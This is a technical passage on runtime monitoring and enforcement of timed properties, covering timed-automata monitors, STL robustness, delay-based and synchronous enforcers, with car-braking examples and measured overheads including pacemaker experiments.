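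To detect a violation from the passage of time alone, the monitor must accept the current time as an input, separate from events. MoniTAal does this and returns a verdict after each event and each time update. The passage of time can also show that a rule has been satisfied. If a rule forbids $b$ during the first 20 time units and no $b$ has occurred, the monitor can report satisfaction once the clock has passed 20.

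In a tick-based monitor, each tick normally adds an event such as $(1,0)$ to the trace, even if the controller does nothing. If the driving software hangs, these events can stop. Suppose it hangs after tick 4 of the example. A monitor that runs only when the controller sends a message would stay in Pending, with an inconclusive verdict, while the car rolled towards the obstacle. The monitor therefore needs its own timer, set for the next time a final verdict is possible. In the dense-time example, no final verdict is possible between times 25 and 50, so the monitor can wait until just after 50 unless an event arrives first.

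The definition of a trace also allows infinite traces in which time never passes a certain point, such as one with events at times 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. No real car produces such a trace, but a monitor that counts them as possible continuations can remain inconclusive even when every realistic continuation would give the same verdict. MoniTAal can exclude them by combining each automaton with a small one that accepts only traces in which time grows without limit. This makes the automata larger and the computation slower.

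### Measured times per event

Grosen and colleagues timed MoniTAal on a rule that requires event $a$ to occur at least once every 10 time units and event $b$ to eventually stop occurring. The table shows their results for 200,000 events. The average per event is the total running time divided by the number of events, and the number of states covers both automata.

| Timestamps | Impossible traces excluded | Most states stored | Average per event | Longest response |
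|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact | no | 3 | 1.7 µs | 38 µs |
| exact | yes | 4 | 4.2 µs | 34 µs |
| intervals | no | 3 | 6.0 µs | 36 µs |
| intervals | yes | 16 | 119 µs | 173 µs |

Even 173 µs is less than 0.2% of a 100 ms tick. A more realistic test used the timing requirements of an industrial gear controller. With exact timestamps, MoniTAal took 4 µs per event on average and 21 µs at most over 10,000 events.

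These figures do not guarantee a response time in a car. Each "longest response" is the mean of the longest responses in 50 runs, so some responses may have taken longer. An onboard computer may also be much slower than the test machine. A safety argument needs a bound on the worst-case response time, which is easier to derive for a fixed table than for a list of zones that changes in length.

On logs of about a million events, MoniTAal was slower than the monitoring tool Reelay but faster than MonPoly on every rule. For one response rule with a deadline of 1,000 time units, Reelay took 0.67 seconds, MoniTAal 2.87 and MonPoly 6.32. The comparison is loose because Reelay and MonPoly handle only safety properties and interpret them on finite traces.

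### Uncertain timestamps

A monitor usually receives an event some time after it happened, because in a car the signal first passes through sensors, converters and a network. To represent uncertainty about when an event happened, the monitor can give the event an interval of possible times. It then issues a final verdict only if all times within the intervals lead to that verdict. Suppose $a$ must occur between times 5 and 6. If the monitor can place $a$ in the interval $[5,6]$, the verdict is "satisfied", but with the interval $[5,7]$ it is inconclusive. The only change to the zone algorithm is to replace the condition $x_G=\tau$ with $x_G\in[l,u]$.

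Giving each event a separate delay interval discards some information, because delays in the same channel tend to be similar. *Monitoring Real-Time Systems under Parametric Delay* (Fränzle, Grosen et al., 2024) divides the delay into a constant but unknown latency and a jitter that varies from event to event. In one example, $a$ must occur within 10 ms and $b$ must not occur within the first 20 ms. The monitor receives $a$ at 17.3 ms and $b$ at 27.1 ms. The system can have met the first requirement only if $a$ was delayed by at least 7.3 ms, and the second only if $b$ was delayed by less than 7.1 ms. Meeting both would require the delays to differ by more than 0.2 ms, so if the jitter is at most 0.2 ms, the system has violated the rule whatever the latency is. With independent intervals and a latency of up to 10 ms, the verdict would be inconclusive, because each requirement could have been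 met on its own.

If the jitter can reach 0.3 ms, the rule may have been satisfied, but only if the latency is between 7 and 7.1 ms. The monitor reports this range with the inconclusive verdict, and an engineer who can measure the latency may be able to determine whether the rule was satisfied. In other cases, no later observation can resolve the verdict, such as when $a$ is due within 10 ms and arrives at the monitor at 15 ms, with no jitter and a latency between 0 and 10 ms.

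The extra precision takes more memory and computing time. Fränzle and colleagues monitored six rules on a simulated gear controller, with a latency of up to 100 time units and a jitter of up to 5. The number of stored states grew from 39 after 1,000 observations to 266 after 10,000, and the longest response time rose from 0.18 ms to more than 1 ms. When there was no delay, the monitor never stored more than 12 states. At ten observations per second, 10,000 observations cover less than 17 minutes of driving, so steady growth would matter on a long journey.

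The model also assumes that all signals have the same latency and that events arrive in the order they happened. Both assumptions may fail in a car, because an obstacle detection has to pass through the perception software while a brake command takes a much shorter route.

Some events may not reach the monitor. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) extends the zone method to this case and lets the monitor use assumptions about the system. These assumptions can rule out some continuations, which can let the monitor reach a final verdict earlier.

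### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL) is the main alternative to automata for monitoring rules about distances and speeds. An STL formula combines numerical conditions, such as $d>10$ for a gap of more than 10 metres, with temporal operators. The formula $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds throughout the period from $a$ to $b$ time units from now, and $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ means that it holds at some point in that period. Without an interval, the operators cover the rest of the signal.

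An STL monitor can compute a number called robustness, which is positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The size of the number indicates by how much. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, describe a software library that generates such monitors and connects them to the Robot Operating System and to the modelling environment MATLAB/Simulink. The robustness $\rho$ of a simple condition is the distance from its threshold, "or" takes the larger of two values, "always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" the maximum:

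$$\rho(d>c,t)=d(t)-c,\qquad \rho(\varphi\vee\psi,t)=\max\big(\rho(\varphi,t),\rho(\psi,t)\big),\qquad \rho(\mathbf{G}\,\varphi,t)=\min_{t'\geq t}\rho(\varphi,t').$$

Under the rule $\mathbf{G}(d>10)$, five measured gaps of 14, 12.5, 10.8, 11.6 and 13 metres have margins of 4, 2.5, 0.8, 1.6 and 3 metres. The robustness is the smallest margin, 0.8. If the third gap had been 9.4 metres, the robustness would have been $-0.6$.

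An automaton for the same rule would report only that no violation has occurred, while the margin shows an engineer that the car came within 0.8 metres of one. If the distance sensor has an error of up to 1 metre, the car may have broken the rule. A margin is also useful for ranking test drives or for correcting a trajectory before it becomes unsafe. REDriver, a system that repairs planned trajectories, uses STL for its rules. Robustness covers errors in measured values but not in timing. Fränzle and colleagues suggest combining it with their method, which covers timing errors.

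The margin is harder to interpret when a rule mixes different quantities. Suppose a car must apply its brakes at more than 20% whenever an obstacle is within 41.3 metres, written as $d>41.3 \vee b>20$. At a distance of 40.3 metres with the brake off, the robustness is

$$\max(40.3-41.3,\;0-20)=-1.$$

The controller cannot move the obstacle, so the robustness of $-1$ is misleading. It makes the violation look like a narrow miss because the rule would have been almost satisfied with the obstacle one metre further away. The value also depends on the units, and would be $-20$ if the distance were measured in centimetres. Yamaguchi and colleagues support a variant of STL that separates inputs from outputs and can hold the inputs fixed. The output robustness here is $-20$, which correctly shows that the brake command fell 20 percentage points short.

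In the five-tick example, the automaton state after tick 4 shows that the controller has not yet issued the required brake command and must do so at the next tick. An enforcer needs this information to decide which commands it can let through. A robustness value does not contain it, although an STL monitor could report the pending requirement separately.

The two kinds of monitor can also report at different times. A formula such as $O\rightarrow\mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}B$, which requires braking within three ticks of a detection, refers to the future. RTAMT rewrites the formula in terms of the past and evaluates it once the three ticks are over. For the detection at tick 2, both monitors report the violation at tick 5. If the controller had braked at tick 3, the automaton would have moved to Braking immediately, while RTAMT would have confirmed the response only at tick 5. RTAMT can rewrite a formula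 this way only if every operator that refers to the future has a time limit.

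## Enforcers that hold events back until they are safe

If two messages arrive too close together, an enforcer can correct the trace by delaying the later one, without altering either message. *Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties* (Pinisetty, Falcone and colleagues, 2012) describes the first enforcers for timed automata, which work this way. The enforcer sits between a sender and a receiver, stores each event on arrival and releases it as soon as the rule permits. It cannot create, drop or reorder events.

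### Conditions on the output

The method uses dense time. A trace is a sequence of pairs $(\delta,a)$, where $\delta$ is the time since the previous event and $a$ is the action. Let $\mathrm{obs}(\sigma,t)$ be the part of the input $\sigma$ that has arrived by time $t$, and $E(\sigma,t)$ the part of the output that has left by then. The fullest account of the method, by Pinisetty, Falcone and colleagues (2014), in *Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties Revisited*, requires that the enforcer never take back an event it has released, and that

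$$E(\sigma,t)\neq\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \exists t'\geq t:\ E(\sigma,t')\models\varphi \quad\text{(soundness)},$$

$$E(\sigma,t)\preceq_d \mathrm{obs}(\sigma,t) \quad\text{(transparency)}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the empty trace, and $\preceq_d$ means that the output contains the input's actions in the same order, possibly without the most recent ones, and that no gap between consecutive events is shorter than in the input.

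This version of soundness is stricter than the general one, which only requires that some continuation of the released trace satisfy the policy. An enforcer that cannot create events cannot supply a missing continuation, so it may release an event only when it already holds everything needed to satisfy the policy. Transparency, however, is weaker, since it would allow an enforcer to hold every event for an hour. A third condition, optimality, prevents this by requiring the enforcer to release each event or group of events as early as the other conditions permit.

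### Two lane-change requests

Suppose a planner sends lane-change requests to another module, and the policy demands at least 3 seconds between any two. In the automaton, every request resets a clock $x$, and a request after the first leads to a trap location if $x<3$. This is a safety property, so the enforcer can settle each event's release time on arrival. For an event $(\delta,a)$ it computes the smallest permissible gap,

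$$\delta'=\min\{\delta''\geq\delta : \text{the automaton is in an accepting location after } (\delta'',a)\}.$$

One process computes the delay $\delta'$ for an event $a$ and puts $(\delta',a)$ in the store. A second process measures the time $d$ since the last release and sends the event when $d=\delta'$. Requests arrive at 4, 5 and 12 seconds.

| Time | What happens | $d$ | Store afterwards | Added delay |
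|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | request A arrives and leaves | 4 s | empty | 0 s |
| 5 s | request B arrives, gap 1 s | 1 s | B, due at $d=3$ | |
| 7 s | request B leaves | 3 s | empty | 2 s |
| 12 s | request C arrives, gap 7 s | 5 s | C, due at $d=7$ | |
| 14 s | request C leaves | 7 s | empty | 2 s |

The enforcer holds B for 2 seconds, as the policy requires. It also holds C for 2 seconds, which the policy does not require, because at 12 seconds, 5 seconds have already passed since the last release. Transparency causes this extra delay, because C arrived 7 seconds after B and so must leave at least 7 seconds after B. Once the enforcer delays one event, it must delay every later event by at least as much. Pinisetty and colleagues mention the obvious remedy, letting gaps shrink as long as no event leaves before it arrives, but leave it for future work.

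A trace that already satisfies a safety property passes through without delay. If no gap is long enough to satisfy the rule, the 2012 algorithm stops accepting events.

### Rules that need several events

If a trace satisfies a co-safety property, it does so after finitely many events, and no later event can change that. In the 2012 paper's example, a user sends a request and must receive a grant 10 to 15 time units later. The request arrives at time 1, the grant at time 9 and a further action at time 14. Releasing the request at time 1 would be unsound, because the grant might never come. At time 9 the enforcer has both events and can widen the gap between them from 8 to 10 time units. It releases the request at time 10, the grant at 20 and the action at 25.

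Many rules about transactions are neither safety nor co-safety properties. For example, a rule may require grants and releases of a shared resource to alternate, with each release 15 to 20 time units after its grant. A trace violates this rule temporarily after each grant and satisfies it again after the release. *Runtime Enforcement of Regular Timed Properties* (Pinisetty, Falcone and colleagues, 2014) extended the method to every property that a timed automaton can express, including such rules.

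The extended enforcer keeps two queues, one for events with a fixed release time and one for events that do not yet form an accepted trace. Each new event joins the waiting events $\sigma_c$, and the enforcer searches for a sequence $w$ with the same actions that takes the automaton from its current state to an accepting one. Each gap between events in $w$ must be at least as long as the corresponding gap in $\sigma_c$, and the first event cannot be scheduled in the past. If such sequences exist, the enforcer chooses one that finishes earliest and moves the whole group to the release queue. Otherwise the group keeps waiting.

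Suppose a grant arrives at time 3 and a release at time 13. The gap of 10 is too short, so the enforcer sends the grant at 13 and the release at 28. A second grant arrives at 16, and the enforcer holds it until its release arrives, but a third grant arrives at 21 instead. Delays cannot fix two grants in a row, so the enforcer sends nothing after the release at 28. *Runtime Enforcement of Regular Timed Properties by Suppressing and Delaying Events* presents a later version of the method that can also drop an event when no delay is appropriate, which may allow the output to continue longer.

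### Rules that delay cannot enforce

Although the construction works for every timed automaton, its output is not always useful. One rule requires a request within 5 time units and a grant within 10, with the count restarting after each grant. A request at time 3 and a grant at time 7 satisfy this rule. But the enforcer cannot release the request until the grant arrives at time 7, when the request's deadline has already passed, so it never releases anything. The empty output is sound and transparent by the definitions above, even though the enforcer has blocked a correct trace. Pinisetty and colleagues call such rules non-enforceable.

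They trace the problem to guards with an upper limit on a clock, that is, guards with $<$, $\leq$ or $=$. Such a limit causes the problem when the clock is already running while the enforcer waits for further events. The resource rule's limit of 20 does not, because its clock starts at the grant and the enforcer decides when the grant leaves. Letting the enforcer shorten gaps would not help with the request rule, because the request would still leave too late.

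Even when a rule is enforceable, an enforcer cannot correct every input by delaying events. If the release arrives 25 time units after its grant, the gap is already too long, and the enforcer cannot shorten it. It also cannot supply an event that never arrives.

### Measured cost per event

The theory assumes that the enforcer computes in zero time. But the 2012 prototype, 500 lines of Python that called the model checker UPPAAL, slowed down as traces grew because it recomputed the whole trace at every event. For a minimum-spacing rule, it handled 37 events per second on a trace of 100 events and about 4 per second on a trace of 1,000.

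The 2014 journal paper describes a new implementation, TIPEX, which continues from the automaton's current state. On random traces of 10,000 to 90,000 events, TIPEX took an average of 0.80 to 0.92 milliseconds per event to compute release times for safety rules, regardless of trace length. The rules included limits of 2, 10 and 20 actions in a given period, and the size of the limit made almost no difference to the computing time. Pinisetty and colleagues conclude that this time is negligible for rules whose time constants exceed 0.1 seconds, because the error is then below 1%.

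Co-safety rules took much longer to enforce. The average time per event rose from 33 milliseconds on traces of 100 events to 291 milliseconds on traces of 900, and the last event of the longest traces took 683 milliseconds, nearly seven 100-millisecond ticks. These traces were a hard case because only the last event allowed the rule to be satisfied. Once a trace has satisfied a co-safety rule, the enforcer has nothing more to compute. TIPEX did not yet cover the remaining regular properties. All the TIPEX figures are means from a 2.2 GHz Intel Core i7 processor.

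### Why brake and steering commands cannot wait

The method can make a car less safe when applied to the braking policy. Suppose a dense-time version of the policy requires a brake command within 0.3 seconds after an obstacle warning. The warning arrives at time 10.0, and a good controller issues the brake command at 10.2. The automaton is in a non-accepting location between the two events, so the enforcer holds the warning until 10.2. It must then preserve the 0.2-second gap, so it releases the brake command at 10.4. The output satisfies the policy, but a car at 20 m/s travels 4 metres further before braking than it would without the enforcer.

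If the controller sends the brake command at 10.5 instead, the gap is too long and no delay can shorten it. The enforcer then holds both events indefinitely and the car does not brake at all. Making the intermediate location accepting would let the warning and a timely brake command pass without delay, but the enforcer would still withhold a late brake command because it would lead to the trap location. Braking late often fails to prevent a collision, but it still reduces the speed of impact.

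The example also assumes that the enforcer can hold back a warning. It may be able to delay the message, but the obstacle is on the road regardless. *Enforcement of (Timed) Properties with Uncontrollable Events* extends the theory to events that an enforcer can neither delay nor intercept. If the warning is such an event, the deadline starts when it occurs, and the enforcer can delay only the brake command.

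Pinisetty and colleagues assume that delaying an event does not affect the events the sender produces afterwards. Steering and throttle commands violate this assumption, because each one moves the car and so changes the controller's next sensor readings. If the enforcer holds a steering command, the car drifts further from its path, and the controller will probably respond by steering harder. The stronger command then joins the queue behind the original, although the controller computed it as if the original had already been applied and had not worked.

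The queue does not clear by itself either. If the controller issues one command per tick and the actuators accept one per tick, a single hold of three ticks leaves three commands always waiting. Every later command then acts 300 milliseconds after the sensor readings it was based on, by which time a car travelling at 20 m/s has moved 6 metres. To catch up, the enforcer would have to discard commands. The synchronous enforcers of Pinisetty and colleagues avoid the queue by correcting a command's content instead of its timing. Sarwar and colleagues still permit delays, but their enforcer can also suppress events and insert new ones.

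### Requests and messages

Enforcers that delay events suit messages that are still useful when they arrive late. Pinisetty and colleagues suggest a firewall that protects a server from overload by spacing out requests, and an enforcer that synchronises streams of events on a network. In a vehicle fleet, cars might request map updates from a server or send routine reports to a control centre. Delaying these messages by a few seconds does little harm, and the rules mostly set minimum gaps between messages, which an enforcer can always create by waiting.

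Delaying a lane-change request is acceptable only if the receiving module checks the lane again before the car moves, a check that steering commands do not get. In the example above, the enforcer holds request B from 5 to 7 seconds, and the gap in the neighbouring lane may close during that time.

A cancellation can be even riskier. Suppose the planner withdraws request B at 5.5 seconds. The spacing rule does not apply to cancellations, but the enforcer must preserve the order of events and the half-second gap between the request and its cancellation. The receiver gets the request at 7 seconds and the cancellation at 7.5, so for half a second it may act on a request that the planner has already withdrawn.

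If the planner repeats an unanswered request every second, the requests arrive three times as fast as they can leave. The tenth one leaves 18 seconds late, and the store keeps growing. Shankar, Pinisetty and Jéron (2023), in *Bounded-Memory Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties*, study enforcers with a limited store, which have to discard events when it is full. Choosing what to discard is harder with timed rules than with untimed ones, because the passage of time also affects whether the remaining events can still satisfy the rule. For repeated lane-change requests, an engineer would probably want to keep only the newest, since it reflects the most recent view of the traffic.

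## Editing commands within the same control cycle

An enforcer for steering and brake commands must respond in the same tick as the controller. The 2017 enforcer by Pinisetty and colleagues does this by editing the content of events, including the sensor readings the controller receives.

### Five conditions

Each event is a pair $(x,y)$ of inputs and outputs. Let $\sigma$ be the trace that the sensors and the controller produce, $E(\sigma)$ the trace that the enforcer releases, and $\varphi$ the policy. Four of the five conditions are

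$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{soundness:} && \exists\sigma':\ E(\sigma)\cdot\sigma'\models\varphi\\
&\text{monotonicity:} && \sigma\preceq\sigma'\ \Rightarrow\ E(\sigma)\preceq E(\sigma')\\
&\text{instantaneity:} && |E(\sigma)|=|\sigma|\\
&\text{transparency:} && \big(\exists\sigma':\ E(\sigma)\cdot(x,y)\cdot\sigma'\models\varphi\big)\ \Rightarrow\ E(\sigma\cdot(x,y))=E(\sigma)\cdot(x,y)
\end{aligned}
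$$

where $\preceq$ means "is a prefix of". Soundness and transparency are the same two conditions as before, now written as formulas. Monotonicity means that the enforcer cannot take back an event, just as a car cannot undo braking that has already happened.

Instantaneity requires the enforcer to release exactly one event for each event that arrives, so it cannot halt the system or delay, drop or insert events. This condition does not limit processing time in milliseconds. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* points out that the method relies on the synchronous hypothesis, the idealised assumption that a program reacts in zero time. On real hardware, the enforcer's checks and the controller's computation must together fit into one tick.

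The 2017 paper's formula for transparency puts the quantifier $\exists\sigma'$ before the whole implication. Read strictly, it protects an event only if every continuation satisfies the policy, which almost never happens. The paper's explanation in words instead matches the version above.

The fifth condition, causality, reflects the order of steps within a tick. The controller computes its output from the input it receives, so the enforcer has to settle the input before it knows the output. Let $q$ be the state of the policy's automaton, meaning its location and clock values, after $E(\sigma)$. Call a state live if it is accepting or the automaton can still reach an accepting state from it. Two sets then contain the permitted choices:

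$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{editI}(q)&=\{x:\ (x,y)\text{ leads from }q\text{ to a live state for some output }y\},\\
\mathrm{editO}(q,x)&=\{y:\ (x,y)\text{ leads from }q\text{ to a live state}\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Causality requires the enforcer to choose from these sets:

$$E(\sigma\cdot(x,y))=E(\sigma)\cdot(x',y')\quad\text{for some }x'\in\mathrm{editI}(q)\text{ and }y'\in\mathrm{editO}(q,x').$$

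Pinisetty and colleagues note that causality implies soundness and instantaneity. It also implies monotonicity, because each step only appends an event. Transparency is therefore the only condition that adds to causality, which determines the events the enforcer may release. It specifies when the enforcer must leave the original event unchanged.

### One tick of the algorithm

The algorithm keeps track of the state $q$ and repeats five steps at every tick:

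1. The enforcer reads the input $x$ from the sensors.
2. If $x$ is in $\mathrm{editI}(q)$, the enforcer sets $x'=x$. Otherwise it picks some $x'$ from $\mathrm{editI}(q)$.
3. It runs the controller on $x'$ and reads the output $y$.
4. If $y$ is in $\mathrm{editO}(q,x')$, the enforcer sets $y'=y$. Otherwise it picks some $y'$ from $\mathrm{editO}(q,x')$.
5. It releases $(x',y')$ and moves the automaton from $q$ to the next state on that event.

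In step 2, the algorithm uses a copy of the automaton without the outputs on its transitions. This copy can be nondeterministic even though the original is deterministic, because two events with the same input and different outputs may lead to different locations. The algorithm still needs to store only one state, because the complete event is available after step 4 and determines the next state in the original automaton.

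An engineer can compute in advance which states are live. In the braking policy, every state outside Violated is live, so both tests only check whether the next location could be, or is, Violated. The enforcer is then little more than the monitor's lookup table with replacement commands in some entries.

The algorithm treats the controller as a function from inputs to outputs. If the controller hangs, step 3 never ends and the enforcer releases no command. A car therefore needs a separate timer with a default command, like the one in the drone enforcer of de Niza and colleagues.

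The enforcer does not notify the controller when it changes the controller's output. Suppose the enforcer brakes while the controller is holding the car at 20 m/s. The controller detects the drop in speed and may open the throttle. The braking policy restricts only the brake, so the enforcer would let the throttle command through, and the car would apply the brake and throttle at once. An engineer can prevent this by adding the throttle to the policy's outputs and forbidding both commands in the same tick.

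Pinisetty and colleagues prove by induction on the number of ticks that the algorithm meets all five conditions for every safety property that satisfies their enforceability condition. The method gains little beyond safety properties, although they present it as covering all regular properties. For example, every finite trace can be extended to satisfy the rule that the controller must eventually brake after an obstacle appears. Transparency therefore requires the enforcer to pass every event, even if the controller never brakes. The braking policy is not strictly a safety property either, but its deadline limits each stay in Pending to three ticks, so the enforcer always applies the brake in time.

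### Braking at the last permitted tick

In the five-tick trace from the discussion of monitors, the controller never brakes. The enforcer changes only the last event.

| Tick | State before | Event read $(O,B)$ | Next location if unchanged | Event released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear, $x=0$ | (0,0) | Clear | (0,0) |
| 2 | Clear, $x=1$ | (1,0) | Pending | (1,0) |
| 3 | Pending, $x=0$ | (0,0) | Pending | (0,0) |
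| 4 | Pending, $x=1$ | (1,0) | Pending | (1,0) |
| 5 | Pending, $x=2$ | (1,0) | Violated | (1,1) |

After tick 5 the automaton is in Braking. If the controller still leaves the brake off at tick 6 while the obstacle is in view, the event $(1,0)$ would again lead to Violated, so the enforcer changes it to $(1,1)$. The enforcer brakes as long as $O$ stays at 1. Once $O$ returns to 0, it lets the controller release the brake.

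The enforcer has the information to brake at tick 2, but transparency requires it to pass the events unchanged at ticks 2, 3 and 4 because the controller could still meet the deadline by braking later. Any enforcer that meets the five conditions must wait until tick 5, so the delay is not a weakness of this particular algorithm.

The car then always faces the worst case for which the engineer calculated the threshold distance. With the earlier figures, the threshold is 41.3 m, the first reading below it may come at 39.3 m, and after three more ticks at 20 m/s the car is 33.3 m from the obstacle, which is exactly its stopping distance at 6 m/s². If the car can brake at only 5 m/s², perhaps because the road is damp, it hits the obstacle at about 8.2 m/s, compared with 2.6 m/s if it had braked at the first detection.

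The policy therefore has to include any safety margin. To stop 5 m short of the obstacle, the engineer can add 5 m to the threshold. Changing the guard from $x<2$ to $x<1$, with the matching change to $x\geq 1$ in the transition to Violated, makes the enforcer brake one tick earlier, which adds 2 m of margin at this speed. Both changes also make the enforcer override controllers that would have braked in time.

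### Choosing among permitted edits

The braking policy has a single binary output, so the enforcer has only one alternative when it must change a command. A policy with more outputs can have several, and Pinisetty and colleagues define two ways to choose among them. A random edit picks any permitted command, while a minimal-distance edit picks one that differs from the original in the fewest bits.

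Suppose the outputs are the brake, the throttle and the left turn signal, and the policy requires the brake, forbids the throttle and leaves the signal unrestricted. The controller sends 011, with the brake off and the throttle and signal on. The permitted outputs are 100, which differs from 011 in three bits, and 101, which differs in two. A minimal-distance edit therefore produces 101 and keeps the signal on. A random edit might switch the signal off, confusing the driver behind without improving safety. Pinisetty and colleagues state that an enforcer with minimal edits exists exactly when one with random edits does, so using minimal edits does not reduce the number of policies the method can enforce.

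Counting bits is a crude measure of how much an edit changes the car's motion. If one bit commands gentle braking and another commands full braking, turning on either changes one bit, so the definition doesn't determine which to choose. A car on an icy road could need gentle braking, and a car close to a pedestrian could need full braking. For numerical commands such as a steering angle, the engineer has to define a distance. There is no natural way to compare a change of 5 degrees in steering with a change of 5 percentage points in braking, so the engineer has to decide how to weight them, and the weights affect how the car behaves in every intervention.

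### Which policies are enforceable

A policy is enforceable if an enforcer that meets all five conditions exists. Let $Q_v$ be the set of states in the trap location and $Q_F$ the set of accepting states. Pinisetty and colleagues prove that a policy is enforceable exactly when

$$\forall q\notin Q_v\ \ \exists\sigma\in\Sigma^{+}:\quad q\xrightarrow{\ \sigma\ }q'\ \text{ with }\ q'\in Q_F.$$

The automaton must be able to reach an accepting state from every non-violating state in one or more steps. The theorem covers only states that the automaton can reach from the start, and a non-accepting state with no path to an accepting state already counts as violating.

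If the condition holds, the first event on the path gives the enforcer an input and an output that it can release. The sets of permitted edits are then never empty, and the algorithm always has a way to continue. If the condition fails, some trace that satisfies the policy leads to an accepting state from which every event causes a violation. Transparency obliges the enforcer to pass that trace unchanged. At the next tick, releasing any event would violate soundness and releasing none would violate instantaneity. (If no accepting state is reachable even at the start, the enforcer already fails at the first tick.)

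A rule that limits a drive to one hour fails the test, because ticks continue whatever the car does, and every event after the last permitted tick is a violation. The braking policy passes, because from Clear, Pending or Braking a single event with $B=1$ leads to an accepting location.

### Obstacles that vanish from the sensor stream

The theorem requires only that some sequence of events, including inputs, lead to an accepting state. For a policy about a car's surroundings, this amounts to assuming the enforcer can choose what is on the road.

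For example, a rule might require an obstacle to clear within two ticks of its first detection. The rule is enforceable because, from every non-violating state, an event with $O=0$ satisfies it. But the enforcer can satisfy it only by editing the sensor stream. When a lorry blocks the road, the enforcer passes two reports of an obstacle and changes the next to "no obstacle", so the controller receives 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and so on for as long as the lorry is there. The enforcer meets all five conditions even though the lorry is still blocking the road.

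The deletion also affects other rules, because the algorithm updates its own state with the edited input. Suppose an engineer combines this rule with the braking policy in one automaton, and the controller never brakes by itself. The enforcer forces the brake on for two ticks, but the next deleted report takes the automaton from Braking to Clear. The controller then has another few ticks without braking, so the car brakes in only two of every six ticks. It decelerates at 2 m/s² on average instead of 6 m/s² and needs about 100 m to stop from 20 m/s.

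Rules that are reasonable on their own can together cause the enforcer to delete an obstacle from the controller's inputs. The rule against jerky driving, which keeps the brake off for five ticks after a release, conflicted with the braking policy when the controller released the brake at tick 10 and an obstacle appeared at tick 11. A monitor would have reported this conflict. The enforcer instead deleted the obstacle at ticks 11 and 12 and passed it on at tick 13, when the braking deadline had moved to tick 16 and the rules no longer conflicted. The log shows no violation, although the controller learned of the obstacle 0.2 seconds late.

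The braking policy alone never causes an input edit. It has five live situations: Clear, Braking, and Pending with $x$ equal to 0, 1 or 2. In each, an event with $B=1$ leads to Clear or Braking for either value of $O$. Every input is therefore in $\mathrm{editI}(q)$, so step 2 of the algorithm passes it unchanged.

An engineer can run the same check on any DTA by going through every pair of a live state and an input. If a pair has no acceptable output, the enforcer will change that input whenever it occurs in that state. To avoid this, the enforcer may have to act earlier. Determining whether it can do so for inputs nobody controls requires analyzing a game against the environment, which is the basis of shields.

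Pinisetty and colleagues observe that if a policy restricts only outputs, the enforcer never modifies inputs. A rule against pressing the brake and throttle together is such a policy, but most driving rules relate a command to a sensor reading. The pairwise check also covers those rules, including the braking policy.

The enforcer already edits inputs in the 2017 paper's worked example. An input $A$ and an output $B$ must alternate, starting with $A$, and never occur together. $B$ must follow $A$ within five ticks. Over five ticks, the enforcer reads 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 for $A$ and passes on 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, deleting two occurrences of $A$ because $B$ has not yet followed. This is harmless for abstract signals, but if $A$ were an obstacle detector, the controller would miss two correct reports.

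### When changing an input is justified

An enforcer can reasonably change an input when the signal is wrong or when two signals contradict each other. Pinisetty and colleagues give the example of a cruise controller that receives a brake request and a cruise request together. The enforcer passes on the brake request and switches off the cruise request. Both requests come from controls inside the car, so dropping one does not remove any information about the road.

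Their other justification is security, since an attacker may feed false inputs to a drone to take control of it, and an enforcer could suppress them. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* describes a similar defence for industrial machinery, in which modules that enforce VDTA policies sit between the controllers and the physical process. However, the policy has to define what makes a signal suspicious. A measured distance that jumps from 20 m to 80 m within 100 ms implies a relative speed of 600 m/s and is almost certainly not the same obstacle moving away. A policy that checks only for such jumps would miss a false reading that changes at a plausible rate.

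An input rule can also correct some sensor noise. The braking policy is vulnerable to a detector that misses an obstacle for single ticks, since each missed reading ends the requirement to keep braking. Suppose an additional rule requires $O$ to stay at 1 for at least three ticks whenever its released value changes from 0 to 1. If the detector misses the obstacle at the second or third of these ticks, the enforcer changes the 0 back to 1, so both the controller and the braking policy receive a continuous detection. However, a single false detection also lasts for three ticks. After the third tick, the rule permits a 0, so later missed readings pass unchanged. A rule of this kind that bridged every gap would keep $O$ at 1 forever after the first detection, because the enforcer's state depends only on released events and an inserted 1 therefore has the same effect as a real detection.

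Wrongly changing $O$ from 0 to 1 may cause needless braking, which can be dangerous with a car close behind, but wrongly changing it from 1 to 0 can hide a pedestrian. The 2017 definitions treat the two edits alike. An engineer could allow the enforcer to add obstacles but never delete them. The enforceability theorem would then no longer apply as it stands, because its proof assumes that the enforcer can choose any input it needs.

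### The pacemaker experiments

Pinisetty and colleagues tested the method on a simulated heart and pacemaker. The inputs were the natural beats the pacemaker senses in the atria and ventricles, and the outputs were the pacing pulses it sends to each. The enforcer covered a few life-critical rules and left the pacemaker's other tasks alone.

The algorithm was implemented in SCCharts, a graphical language for safety-critical systems, and the SCCharts tools generated an enforcer from each rule. The generated program has three parts, which handle inputs, run the controller and handle outputs. One rule requires a ventricular beat within a set interval after each atrial beat. The enforcer can always supply the missing pulse itself and never needs to change an input, so an optimisation step removed the input part.

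Each test ran for 100,000 ticks of 1 ms on an 800 MHz ARM processor. The researchers averaged ten runs with a complex heart model and ten with a simple one. In the table, the added time per tick is the difference in running time from the run without an enforcer, divided by the number of ticks.

| Rule enforced | Added time per tick, complex heart | Increase | Added time per tick, simple heart | Increase |
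|---|---|---|---|---|
| no simultaneous pacing of atria and ventricles | 0.35 µs | 0.67% | 0.33 µs | 6.59% |
| ventricular beat soon enough after an atrial beat | 0.55 µs | 1.05% | 0.49 µs | 9.79% |
| atrial beat soon enough after a ventricular beat | 0.64 µs | 1.23% | 0.50 µs | 10.14% |
| minimum time between ventricular beats | 0.68 µs | 1.29% | 0.37 µs | 7.43% |
| maximum time between ventricular beats | 0.74 µs | 1.42% | 0.49 µs | 9.96% |
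| both rules linking atrial and ventricular beats | 2.42 µs | 4.61% | 1.24 µs | 25.02% |

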